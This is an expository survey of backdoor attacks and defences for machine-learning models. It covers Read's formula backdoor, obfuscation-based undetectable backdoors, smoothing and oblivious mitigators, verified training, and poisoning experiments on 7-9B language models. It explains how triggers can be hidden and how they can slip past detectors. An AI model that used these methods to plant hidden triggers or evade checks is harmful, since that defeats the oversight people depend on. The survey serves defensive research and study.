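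A defender who checks depth looks at how f′ computed its output on x′ and rejects x′ if the path was unusually long, without finding out what f would have output. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the structure of the model in this way. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to separate them from all the others, and a mechanistic defence checks for signs of that separation while the model is running.

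Those signs can be hard to find in Boolean formulas, which combine input bits using AND and OR gates. A defender might record which combinations of 0s and 1s each gate receives on random inputs, then reject x′ if it produces a rare combination at any gate. Thomas Read found a backdoor that this test misses.

In Read's example, the original formula is f = xₙ AND xₙ₋₁. The backdoored formula is a chain that starts with u₁ = x₁. For each k from 2 to n − 1, it computes

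uₖ = (uₖ₋₁ OR (xₙ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ,

and its output is uₙ₋₁.

When xₙ is 1, each uₖ equals xₖ, so the output is xₙ₋₁, which is correct. When xₙ is 0, uₖ is 1 only if the bits x₁ to xₖ are all 1. The formula should then output 0, but it outputs 1 if the first n − 1 bits are all 1. So f and f\* differ on only one input, a row of 1s followed by a single 0.

On this trigger, every link in the chain carries a 1. Links also often carry a 1 on ordinary inputs, because xₙ is 1 half the time, so testing one gate at a time cannot show whether a 1 comes from the trigger or from xₙ. Christiano and colleagues point out that, on a random input, every gate receives each of its four possible input combinations with probability at least 1/8. When n = 31, the trigger is one input in about two billion, but no gate receives a rare combination of inputs on it.

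The defender could catch this backdoor by rewriting the formula as

(x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁).

With n = 31, the long AND equals 1 on the trigger but on only about one random input in a billion. Checking pairs of values would also work here. For example, xₙ = 0 and u₂₀ = 1 occur together on about one input in two million. But the defender doesn't know in advance which rewriting or which pairs will reveal a backdoor, and an attacker can write the same function in many ways.

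### Obfuscation and punctured keys

Christiano and colleagues proved that if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. An attacker can insert a backdoor that changes a circuit's output on only one of its 2ⁿ inputs, and a polynomial-time defender given that input can detect the backdoor only negligibly better than by tossing a coin. ARC notes that such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

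Kalavasis and colleagues used this same kind of obfuscation to hide backdoors in deep networks. It guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025, *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*).

This guarantee covers only circuits that agree on every input, but a backdoored function must differ from the original on at least one. The proof handles this difference with a puncturable pseudorandom function. The owner of a key K can "puncture" it at an input x\*, producing a key that computes the function everywhere except at x\*. To anyone who has only the punctured key, the function's value at x\* looks like a random bit.

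One-way functions are enough to build such a function. One method arranges random-looking seeds in a tree, with K at the root. A pseudorandom generator turns each seed into two new ones, one for each value of the next input bit, and the output on x comes from the seed at the end of the path that x describes. The key punctured at the three-bit input 101 consists of the seeds for 0, 11 and 100. These seeds are enough to compute the other seven outputs, but they don't reveal the seed for 101. For 100-bit inputs, a punctured key contains 100 seeds.

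The attacker in the proof makes D uniform and picks a random key K. The original function f is an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with key K. When the attacker learns the trigger x\*, they puncture the key at x\*, write the wrong answer for that input into the circuit and obfuscate the result to obtain f\*.

A hybrid argument then shows that an efficient defender cannot distinguish the two cases of the game. It turns the pair (f, x) into the pair (f\*, x\*) in small steps, none of which an efficient test can detect:

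1. Replace x with x\*. This changes nothing, since both are random inputs and the attacker chose f before seeing x\*. The step relies on the rule that the trigger is random and uses no cryptography.
2. Replace f with f̃, an obfuscated circuit that contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x\*. The circuits behind f and f̃ compute the same function, and the attacker can pad them to the same size. Indistinguishability obfuscation therefore hides the change, even from a test that knows x\*.
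3. Replace f̃ with f\* by flipping the stored answer. The two functions now differ, so this step depends on puncturing. Suppose a test could tell f̃ from f\*. Someone with only the punctured key could then take a bit that might be the correct answer, build a circuit around it, obfuscate that circuit and run the test. This would reveal whether the bit was correct, which the security of the punctured key rules out. Because the obfuscator is efficient, the whole procedure would be efficient too.

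The advantages at each step add up, so if the best efficient test has an advantage of at most a in step 2 and b in step 3, the defender wins with probability at most ½ + (a + b)/2. Both a and b shrink faster than any inverse polynomial.

A defender with unlimited time could try all 2ⁿ keys until one matched f′ on a few hundred random inputs, then use that key to check the answer on x′. The backdoor is therefore protected only by the time this search would take.

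### Where the impossibility result applies

A defender who had the secret key K could skip the search. They could win every game against the attacker in the proof by computing the pseudorandom function on x′ and rejecting if f′ gave a different answer. A bank that could make Snoogle disclose how it built the model might therefore detect a backdoor hidden in the finished model.

The honest function in this proof is itself an obfuscated circuit whose outputs look random, so it would be useless for assessing loans. A useful classifier must follow some pattern, and if the bank can learn that pattern, the voting defence still works when ε is small enough. Obfuscation doesn't help the attacker here, because voting uses only the model's outputs. The impossibility result therefore matters most for decisions that the defender cannot predict.

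There is good evidence that efficient obfuscators exist for ordinary computers. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, constructed one from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied, and Hsieh and colleagues report that later constructions need only three. But these constructions remain impractical, as Bogdanov and colleagues note, so the theorem doesn't describe a likely attack.

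The best-supported constructions also depend on bilinear maps, which quantum computers can attack. Researchers have tried to base obfuscation on lattice problems instead. Hsieh and colleagues review recent proposals and report that others have found attacks on, or counterexamples to, the assumptions behind all of them. They offer a new assumption designed to avoid the known attacks. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, still call the existence of quantum-resistant obfuscation the main question in the field. The impossibility theorem therefore has much weaker support against a defender with a large quantum computer.

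ARC suggests that a private puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured key also hides the punctured point, might be enough for the proof. Cryptographers have built such functions from the Learning With Errors assumption. If ARC is right, the result would depend on this assumption instead of general-purpose obfuscation. The assumption is more standard, and most cryptographers expect it to withstand quantum computers.

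### The search for a natural example

Christiano and colleagues knew of no natural class that was efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and they called finding one a central challenge. Their candidate, in Question 7.1, was the class of polynomial-size circuits with logarithmic depth, which compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had shown that this class has no efficient PAC learner if computing discrete cube roots is hard.

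As of December 2026, it still seems to be an open question whether the class is efficiently defendable. The obfuscation proof does not apply to it, because an obfuscated circuit need not have logarithmic depth. But Read's example does rule out the simplest gate-by-gate defence for formulas.

Decision trees have since become another candidate. In *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, Vardi (2026) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can PAC learn trees with at most N leaves on N-bit inputs. The proof assumes that solving Learning With Errors in dimension n takes more than about 2^(n^β) steps for some fixed β between ½ and 1, such as 0.51. An earlier hardness proof relied on less widely studied assumptions. Under a stronger version of the assumption, Vardi's lower bound on the learning time is close to the best known algorithm's running time of N^(O(log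 N)).

In Vardi's proof, anyone with a public key can produce as many labelled examples as they like by encrypting random bits, so a learner that could predict the labels would break the encryption. Vardi makes the decryption rule simple enough for a small decision tree by expanding each encrypted message into large tables of precomputed values. Decryption then reads only a few table entries, at positions that depend on the secret key.

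The entries in these tables are closely related, so the inputs are far from uniform. The depth rule covers only uniform inputs, a case Vardi leaves open. If Vardi's assumption holds, an efficient defence for trees that worked under every distribution would make trees the natural example that Christiano and colleagues wanted. They suspected, but did not prove, that similar fast defences might work for other piecewise constant functions, perhaps even without uniform inputs.

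## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that cannot tell whether its classifier has a backdoor could treat all classifiers as suspect and process their answers so that a backdoor would no longer work. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. They credit the analogy to Or Zamir.

### Averaging over noise

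Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed one such treatment, randomised smoothing, in 2022 alongside their backdoors. Researchers already used it against ordinary adversarial examples. The bank makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and averages the results.

This might work against a signature backdoor, for example. If the noise flips each bit with probability 1%, a 512-bit signature survives intact in only about 0.6% of the copies, so the backdoor barely affects the average.

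The theorem concerns a model h that gives a score between −1 and 1 to inputs with d entries. The smoothed score h̃(x) is the average of h(x + t), where each entry of t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. It satisfies two bounds:

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ 3.85 · ‖x − y‖ / σ

error of h̃ ≤ error of h + 2Lσ√d

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs x and y, and the error is the average gap between a model's score and the correct one. The correct scores of two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them.

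The first bound holds for every model, even one built maliciously. A trigger must have a length of at least about σ/4 to move the smoothed score by 1. With about 1,060 noisy copies, the bank can estimate a smoothed score to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of entries.

The second bound, which assumes that inputs are spread evenly over some region, is much weaker. Suppose every entry lies between 0 and 1. Two inputs are then at most √d apart, so the correct score varies by at most L√d. Giving every application the score midway between the lowest and highest correct scores would therefore produce an error of at most L√d/2. At σ = ¼, the bound on the extra error from smoothing is also L√d/2, yet this much smoothing protects only against triggers with a length of about 0.06.

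In practice, smoothing may reduce accuracy far less than the bound allows. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues cite experiments by Jeremy Cohen and others in which several networks stayed accurate after smoothing. Since the first bound requires no assumptions, the bank can safely smooth the model and then measure its accuracy.

But an attacker who knows σ can prepare for it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that Snoogle could use a larger trigger, or protect the signature with an error-correcting code so that the check still recognises it after some bits have flipped. In the extreme case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would also make the classifier useless on honest applications. They say the method does not give absolute immunity.

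Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues raise the more basic objection that smoothing gives nearby inputs similar scores but doesn't make those scores correct. If Snoogle knows which application it wants to favour, it can corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near that application.

If an application has 10,000 entries between 0 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1, the noisy copies lie at a distance of about 10 from the original, while a random application typically lies at least 29 away. Snoogle can therefore make the model approve everything within a distance of 11, with little effect on its accuracy and without changing any decision that the bank is likely to test. Averaging over the noisy copies will then still give the backdoor's answer.

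### Correcting a program with its own answers

The alternative is to query the model at points that are far from the suspect input but still carry information about it. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program P should add and subtract numbers modulo n, meaning that results wrap around at n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, we can pick a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P to add the two results. With n = 100, x = 7, y = 5 and u = 61, the three answers should be 68, 44 and 12.

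Each call fails with probability 15%, so all three succeed with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. That is worse than calling P directly. But if P is wrong about 7 + 5, calling it directly will fail every time, whereas each new u gives another chance of success. With 101 values of u, the probability that most runs give the right answer is about 99%. With 501 values, the probability that they don't is around one in ten million.

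The user never works out which sums P gets wrong, but the example depends on the errors being scattered at random. An attacker could make P fail on every sum that involves 7, which is only about 2% of all sums, and the first call would then always fail. To work against a backdoor, a method has to make each query, taken by itself, look like an ordinary random input, because the attacker can't corrupt many of those without making the model visibly inaccurate.

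### What counts as clean

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a backdoor very broadly, as an attacker's malicious choice among the many models accurate enough to satisfy the bank. The defence replaces that choice with a canonical one, which the defender defines independently of the supplier's model.

The canonical model can be random. It might be what the bank would get by running an honest training algorithm itself, or a random pick from all sufficiently accurate models. A mitigator is a procedure that takes the supplier's model f̃ and possibly some clean labelled data. It is secure if, for every f̃ with an error of at most ε₀, two conditions hold:

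- Its output has nearly the same distribution as the canonical model.
- Its output has an error of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

In the strictest version, "nearly the same" means a negligible total variation distance. For models that output numbers, a looser version requires only that the answers differ by at most a chosen amount δ.

The argument for trusting the output resembles the one for differential privacy, where people can safely contribute their data because the published result would be almost the same without it. Here, the bank would have almost the same model whatever Snoogle had done.

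The bank can check the condition on f̃ by measuring its accuracy on a random sample. The only security assumption is therefore about the real world, namely that the correct labels nearly follow some simple kind of rule and that the attacker cannot control them.

A bank could meet this definition by throwing the classifier away and training its own. A mitigator is therefore useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new classifier. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues construct one global mitigator for yes-or-no rules, and several local mitigators, which take fewer resources than the global one, for rules that output a number.

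### Keeping the large weights

The global result applies to yes-or-no rules on n bits. If we write each bit and each answer as 1 or −1, every such rule is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. The majority of three bits, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The weights are the rule's Fourier coefficients. A rule is τ-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least τ in size, so this one is ½-heavy. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so a τ-heavy rule has at most 1/τ² non-zero weights.

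Suppose Snoogle supplies this rule with a backdoor that flips 1% of the answers under a uniform distribution. Flipping 1% of answers changes each weight by at most 0.02. The four real weights therefore keep a size of at least 0.48, and all the others stay below 0.02. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Query the model to find every parity with a large weight.
2. Discard the model.
3. Estimate the weights of those parities from clean labelled data.
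4. Add up the weighted parities and take the sign.

The first step uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. It splits the parities into groups by whether they include the first bit, then the second, and so on, and drops any group whose total squared weight is too small. Few groups can remain at any stage, because the total squared weight of all the parities is limited.

The attacker can influence the result only through the list of parities, and the list is the same for every backdoor of the permitted size. Copying the weights from the model would take less work, but it would let the attacker shift them slightly.

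Mitigation can be much faster than training from scratch. For example, decision trees of depth 10 on 1,024 bits are τ-heavy with τ = 2/1,024. A standard algorithm that learns them from random examples has to consider every parity of up to ten bits, about 3 × 10²³ in all, while the defender's list has at most 262,144 entries. For trees whose depth is the logarithm of n, the mitigator runs in polynomial time, but researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these trees from random examples.

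However, the theorem requires uniform inputs and an error rate of at most (τ/12)² for both the supplier's model and the best heavy rule. For these trees, that is one error in 38 million inputs. This limit seems stricter than necessary for yes-or-no answers. Two models with error rates of at most ε₀ disagree on at most a fraction 2ε₀ of inputs, which shifts each weight by at most 4ε₀. An error rate of τ/12, or one in 6,144, would therefore be low enough to keep the list intact.

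The defender also needs a lot of clean data. For a final error rate of 1%, the theorem's bound is at least on the order of 26 million examples.

### Extrapolating along a line

The local results apply to models that output a number. Suppose the honest model estimates how much an applicant can safely borrow, using a linear function of the n entries of the application. The bank wants the value of this function at an input x\* that the attacker may have chosen.

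Copying the adder's trick, the bank could pick a random point u and add the model's answers at u and x\* − u. But the position of the second point depends on x\*, so the attacker might have corrupted the model there, and the point might not even be a possible application. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use two points on a straight line through x\* instead:

1. Draw a random input x, and follow the line from x\* through x to the edge of the region of possible inputs.
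2. Pick a second point x′ on that line in such a way that x′, taken by itself, is also a uniformly random input.
3. Draw a straight line through the model's answers at x and x′, and read off its value at x\*.
4. Repeat with new pairs, discard those whose points are too close together, and take the median.

In the second step, choosing x′ uniformly along the line would put too many points near x\*. If the region is a ball centred at x\*, for example, half the points would land in the inner half of the radius, which contains only 2⁻ⁿ of the ball's volume. The correct method places x′ at a distance t·V^(1/n) from x\*, where t is the length of the line and V is a random number between 0 and 1. In 100 dimensions, half of all points then fall in the outermost 0.7% of the line.

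Extrapolating from two points so close together magnifies errors. If x and x′ are at distances 0.99 and 0.98 from x\*, the estimate is 99 times the answer at x′ minus 98 times the answer at x. Errors of 0.001 in those answers could throw the estimate off by almost 0.2.

The theorem assumes that inputs are uniform over a convex region, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. It also assumes that, for at least 99% of inputs, the correct value is within δ/20n of a linear rule and the supplier's model is within δ/20n of the correct value. The model's outputs on the remaining inputs can be arbitrary. Then, for every x\*, the mitigator's answer is within δ of the linear rule with probability at least 1 − 4e⁻ˢ, where s sets the number of repetitions.

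The mitigator draws 320 × s pairs and needs no clean data. With s = 10, it makes at most 6,400 queries and fails less than 0.02% of the time, whether an application has ten entries or a million. Fitting a new linear rule would take a number of labelled examples roughly proportional to n, the number of entries.

The drawback is that the supplier must provide a very accurate model. With 100 entries, a bank that wants an answer within 1,000 of the right amount needs a model that is accurate to within 0.50 on 99% of applications. Few real lending rules are linear to that precision.

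The attacker also has full control over the answer within the permitted error. For example, Snoogle could add almost 1,000 to a favoured customer's borrowing limit. The bank can reduce the effect of this tampering by adding a random offset to the answer and rounding the result down to a multiple of some larger amount. If it rounds to multiples of 20,000, the tampering changes the rounded figure at most 5% of the time, but the figure is much less precise.

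#### Using clean data to remove the bias

A second mitigator deals with both problems when the noise in the correct labels is benign, that is, random, symmetric around zero and independent of the input. The defender compares the model's answers with clean labels to estimate how far the attacker has pushed the extrapolations, then subtracts this bias. The attacker can still make the answers more variable, but cannot raise or lower their average.

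The remaining errors are symmetric, though up to a third of the estimates may be wildly wrong. The defender therefore splits the estimates into batches, takes the median of each batch and averages the medians. The more common method, averaging each batch and then taking the median of the averages, fails here because most batches of two or more could contain a wildly wrong estimate.

With about √n · ln n clean examples, the error grows from δ/n to δ/n^(1/10), instead of to δ. The result holds only when n is "large enough", which by the theorem's formula means more than about 10⁵¹ entries. The bound on the chance of failure is also weak at realistic sizes. With a million clean examples, it cannot fall below about 33%. For any ordinary number of entries, a bank with that much data should fit a new linear rule instead. As it stands, the result is more useful as evidence that a defender can remove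 an attacker's bias than as a practical method.

### Rules that curve

The same approach works if the honest rule is a polynomial of degree d, such as a quadratic. Along any straight line, the rule becomes a polynomial in one variable, so d + 1 points determine it. The defender picks d + 1 points on a line through x\*, each uniformly random on its own, fits the polynomial, and computes its value at x\*. The defender repeats this for many lines and takes the median of the values.

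This again needs no clean data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n. For a quadratic rule, about 5,500 queries bring the chance of failure down to 0.01%. But the permitted error in the supplier's model is now

δ / (4 · (80nd²)^d),

so errors grow by a factor of n^O(d). With 100 entries and d = 2, an answer within 1,000 requires a model that is accurate to within about 0.00000024. The model may also be arbitrarily wrong on at most 1/20d of inputs, or 2.5% here.

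Some loss of this kind is unavoidable for a defender who wants the true rule's value at every point. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare two polynomials on a ball of radius 1. One is zero everywhere, and the other is (1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2), for even d. They differ by 1 at the centre, but almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, where the second polynomial is also nearly zero.

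With n = 10,000 and d = 4, the two functions differ by less than 0.0001 on all but a fraction e⁻⁵⁰ of the ball. A supplier's model that outputs zero everywhere approximates both extremely well, so the defender can't tell which value to give at the centre. The general argument shows that errors must grow by a factor of at least about n^(d/4), but leaves open whether a better method could improve on the current factor of roughly n^d.

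### Why the defender needs to know the input distribution

All of these mitigators assume a particular input distribution. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman to show that no mitigator that works for every distribution can be substantially more efficient than learning from scratch.

If the supplier is honest and delivers a perfect model, the mitigator is a learner that can query the correct label of any input. Someone without the model could simulate this by collecting a large sample of clean labelled data, running the mitigator as if those examples were the only possible inputs, and looking up the answer to each query in the sample. The mitigator must also work for this artificial distribution, so it produces a rule that is accurate on the sample and therefore, if the sample is large enough, on the original distribution.

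The imitation takes about as long as the mitigator, plus the time to collect a sample whose size grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. It fails for a mitigator that requires uniform inputs, because a sample covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

Knowing the distribution is not enough if the labels follow no pattern. Suppose the correct label of every n-bit string is an independent coin toss. Each query to the model then reveals one label and gives no information about the others, so a clean example is about as useful as a query. Any mitigator that uses k clean examples and q queries is no better than a learner with about 2(k + q) clean examples, as long as both numbers are well below 2ⁿ.

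Christiano and colleagues needed obfuscation for their impossibility result because their defender can read the model. The argument here is much simpler because the mitigator can only query the model. It does not rule out a more efficient mitigator that reads the weights.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* calls oblivious defence the natural response when a defender cannot obtain representative examples of the trigger. That describes its purpose fairly, but the proofs cover only a few simple kinds of rule. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary and ask whether broader families of rules that are common in real data have the same structure.

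### How this differs from the defendability game

In both oblivious defence and the defendability game of Christiano and colleagues, a defender has a suspect model and must judge an input, but the attacker's powers differ between the two.

| | Defendability game | Oblivious defence |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input | Chance, after the attacker has fixed the original function | The attacker, who may pick any input in the region |
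| Who chooses the correct labels | The attacker, who picks the input distribution and a function from a known class | Nature; the labels may be noisy but must nearly follow a simple rule |
| Access to the model | Full description | Queries only |
| Clean labelled data | None; the suspect model supplies all labels | Needed for Fourier-heavy rules and for removing bias; otherwise none |
| Goal | Decide whether the input is the trigger, which for yes-or-no answers means recovering the original function's answer | Give nearly the same answer as a canonical model that is accurate on average |

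The first row matters most for the bank, because the voting defence gives no guarantee when a customer adds a secret vector to an application. The linear mitigator covers this case if the altered application is still in the permitted region. It can do so because a linear rule's values at random points determine its value everywhere else.

The goals also differ in how they treat legitimate exceptions. Suppose an honest classifier approves everyone with an income of at least 40,000 and, for some good reason, one applicant with 12,000. In the game, a defender who rejects that approval has raised a false alarm. A canonical model may refuse the applicant and still be secure, since one refusal hardly affects its average accuracy. Oblivious defence can therefore remove legitimate exceptions along with backdoors.

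### Verified training and certified randomness

With verified training, the bank doesn't need the honest rule to be simple. If Snoogle proves that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data with genuinely random numbers, the model is a sample from honest training. This is one of the canonical models that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues suggest.

The random numbers matter as much for the deep-network backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues as for the random Fourier feature backdoor, because both differ from honest training only in how the trainer generates the first layer's randomness. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that if the bank doesn't supply the numbers itself, Snoogle could prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together.

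In the version with servers, each server commits to a secret random number, for example by publishing it in a sealed cryptographic form. After all have committed, they reveal their numbers and add them, wrapping around at a fixed maximum. The total is random even if only one server chose its number honestly, because the others had to commit before they could see it.

Even if Snoogle proves that the numbers came from a genuine random source, the bank has to make sure that Snoogle draws them only once. Otherwise, Snoogle could train 1,000 networks honestly, with a new draw for each, and deliver one that happens to approve a friend's borderline application. Every step of that network's training run would pass the check.

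With certified randomness, an attacker can no longer build a secret direction into the first layer. An honest network may still contain pairs of inputs that collide, as in the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, but the trainer has no advantage in finding them. Verification also stops Snoogle from adding a signature check or editing the weights afterwards, because the delivered model would not match the proof.

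It does not stop poisoning if Snoogle supplies the data, because an algorithm run honestly will still learn from altered examples. It also does not remove the adversarial examples that honest training produces, or help a bank that buys a finished model without a proof.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hope that such proofs will require less computation as the technology matures. They consider the need for an agreed training procedure a more serious problem. They leave the case of a bank that also buys Snoogle's expertise to future work.

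## Backdoors planted through training data alone

Verified training does not prevent poisoning. Many attackers have no other option, because they can only slip examples into a data set that someone else will train on. The cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, and the backdoors that followed them, all required more control, over either the network or the randomness of its training. Masahiro Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) proves that an attacker limited to poisoning cannot achieve the same kind of hardness.

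### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko uses the term "verifier" for the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If the trigger is a single word, a defender can block that word. But if it is a writing style or a sentence structure, the attacker can produce endless new triggers, and the defender needs to know the rule itself. The attacker wants a rule that nobody else can work out from any number of example triggers.

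In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, the rule affects the model only through the labels of training examples. The attacker may choose the distribution of the examples and may run the training, but the architecture, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on the rule. The attack succeeds if the backdoor fires on most new triggers and on few other new inputs, all drawn from the same distribution as the training examples.

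Suppose Snoogle trains a model on 10,000 labelled examples, and the resulting backdoor fires on 95% of new triggers and 5% of other inputs. Training the model and then checking whether the backdoor fires on a new input together form a learning algorithm for the secret rule that separates triggers from other inputs, because the result matches the rule 95% of the time. This algorithm gets all its information about the rule from the labels, so a defender with 10,000 examples of the same kind can run it too.

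If an efficient algorithm can learn the rule, a defender can reconstruct it from no more examples than the attacker used. If no efficient algorithm can learn it, as with a rule based on a pseudorandom function, no efficient attacker can install it by poisoning.

A secret key does not help an attacker who controls only the training data. If the key arrives with the input, for example in a hidden instruction to a language model, a defender with white-box access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies. Nor can this attacker plant the obfuscated circuits that Christiano and colleagues used to defeat every efficient defender, because their attacker writes the backdoored function directly.

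### Learnable and hard rules in language models

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the backdoor's response was a fixed sentence. Under the learnable rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number had its own secret weight, and a list was a trigger if dividing the weighted sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512.

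The attacker fine-tuned each model to output the fixed sentence when the input was a trigger. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, with the same number of labelled examples, to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows the results with 10,000 poisoned triggers. Accuracy is the average of the scores on triggers and on other inputs, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker on its own training examples |
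|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% | 87% |

With only ten triggers, both sides were close to chance even on the learnable rule, and their accuracy rose together as the number grew.

Recovering the weights in the hard rule is a version of Learning With Rounding, a close relative of Learning With Errors. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for the hardness of that problem to guarantee security, so the experiment tests whether ordinary fine-tuning can learn the rule. The attacker and defender also used the same kind of learner, so it is unsurprising that both failed. A defender with a better algorithm might have succeeded.

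A second experiment used triggers made of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy, testing sample sizes spaced about a factor of three apart. Their typical results never differed by more than one step in sample size.

The third experiment used three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Averaged over the four models, the attacker's accuracy was 86% for the sentence-structure attack, 79% for the style attack and 90% for the word-pattern attack. The defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, which does not make their rules hard to learn.

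### What the defender must already have

The defender in the theorem starts with thousands of correctly labelled triggers, but a bank that has never caught a fraudulent application has none. Kaneko suggests that triggers could come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an attack, but leaves open how hard it is to collect a representative set.

A defender who lacks perfect labels can sometimes use software that searches a model for its trigger. Kaneko used such a tool to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by checking whether the backdoored model gave the fixed sentence. For triggers of one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many, and for ten strings most runs failed.

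The proof also assumes that the defender's examples come from the same distribution that the attacker trained on and that is used to evaluate the backdoor. It does not cover an attacker who trains on specially optimised inputs and later uses a different kind of trigger.

Reconstructing the rule also requires a test that shows whether the backdoor has fired. This was easy in the experiments, because no honest answer would match the fixed sentence. But a defender who knows that sentence can already recognise a trigger by running the suspect model and checking its output for the sentence, without reconstructing the rule. The loan example has no such simple test, because "approve" is also the right answer to many honest applications.

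The theorem also assumes that the defender already knows a backdoor exists and has examples of it, so reconstructing the rule is different from detecting a backdoor. The result is therefore more useful as a limit on what attackers can install than as a method of defence.

Even as a limit, it does not cover backdoors that only need to work on memorised inputs. The last column of the table shows that the models memorised most of their training labels under the hard rule but learned nothing that carried over to new inputs. That attack failed by Kaneko's definition, but it might satisfy a supplier who only wants to favour a fixed list of people, as in the tax-office example. If the names follow no pattern, finding half of them does not help identify the rest.

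### Room for a second rule

A model can only memorise such exceptions if it has spare capacity. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalises this idea. In its setup, the learner chooses, from a known class, a function that fits all the training data, including the poisoned examples. The attacker picks an alteration that leaves the true label unchanged, applies it to ordinary examples and gives them the wrong label.

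The memorisation capacity of the problem is the largest number of separate groups of unusual inputs that the class can label in every possible way while still agreeing with the true rule on ordinary data with probability 1. It is never larger than the VC dimension.

Suppose the annual income on every honest loan application is exactly twelve times the monthly income. A linear classifier can put any weight on the discrepancy between the two figures without changing its decisions on honest applications, because their discrepancy is always zero. Poisoned examples with a small discrepancy and the label "approve" can therefore teach the classifier to approve anyone who misstates their monthly income in the same way. In general, if an application has d entries but honest applications vary in only s independent directions, the capacity is at least d − s.

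If honest applications instead fill the whole region of possible inputs, any two different linear classifiers label some of them differently, so the capacity is zero. Manoj and Blum proved that poisoning can succeed, in their sense, exactly when the capacity for the alterations the attacker can make is at least 1.

An attack counts as successful here only if it works however much clean data the learner has, and if the class contains a backdoored function that is never wrong on ordinary inputs. A backdoor that changes the decision on one ordinary application in a million does not qualify, although it would be a valid move in Christiano and colleagues' game. A capacity of zero therefore doesn't protect a bank with limited data from every attack.

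Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, distinguishes memorisation capacity from the memorisation that researchers usually study in neural networks. A network may have to memorise rare but genuine examples to perform its task well, whereas memorisation capacity measures how much more it can memorise beyond what the task requires.

The theory also links screening to robust training. Manoj and Blum assume that the learner knows which alterations the attacker might use and can search for the classifier that does best against all of them. If the attacker has poisoned a small enough share of the data, removing enough of the poison is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists the triggers, in that a method for either task gives a method for the other.

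### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that screening cannot tell poisoned examples from genuine ones without assumptions about the data or the attack. They added hats to pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every poisoned picture was still a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat, but a classifier trained on the result tended to label other objects as cats when hats were added to them.

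Some triggers occur in training data without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on the unaltered ImageNet data label the picture "tennis ball". The data alone is not enough to tell a planted pattern from one that was already there.

This argument rests on examples, unlike the theorems about cryptographic backdoors, but it explains why each family of defences has a characteristic weakness. Some defences assume that poisoned examples stand apart in the network's internal representation, and an attacker who knows this can make them blend in. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be something larger, such as a hat. Others assume that learning the poisoned examples makes the model worse on clean ones, but correctly labelled poison need not have this effect.

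Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature's strength is how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other inputs that have it. They argue that if a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defence would have no reason to flag the trigger first.

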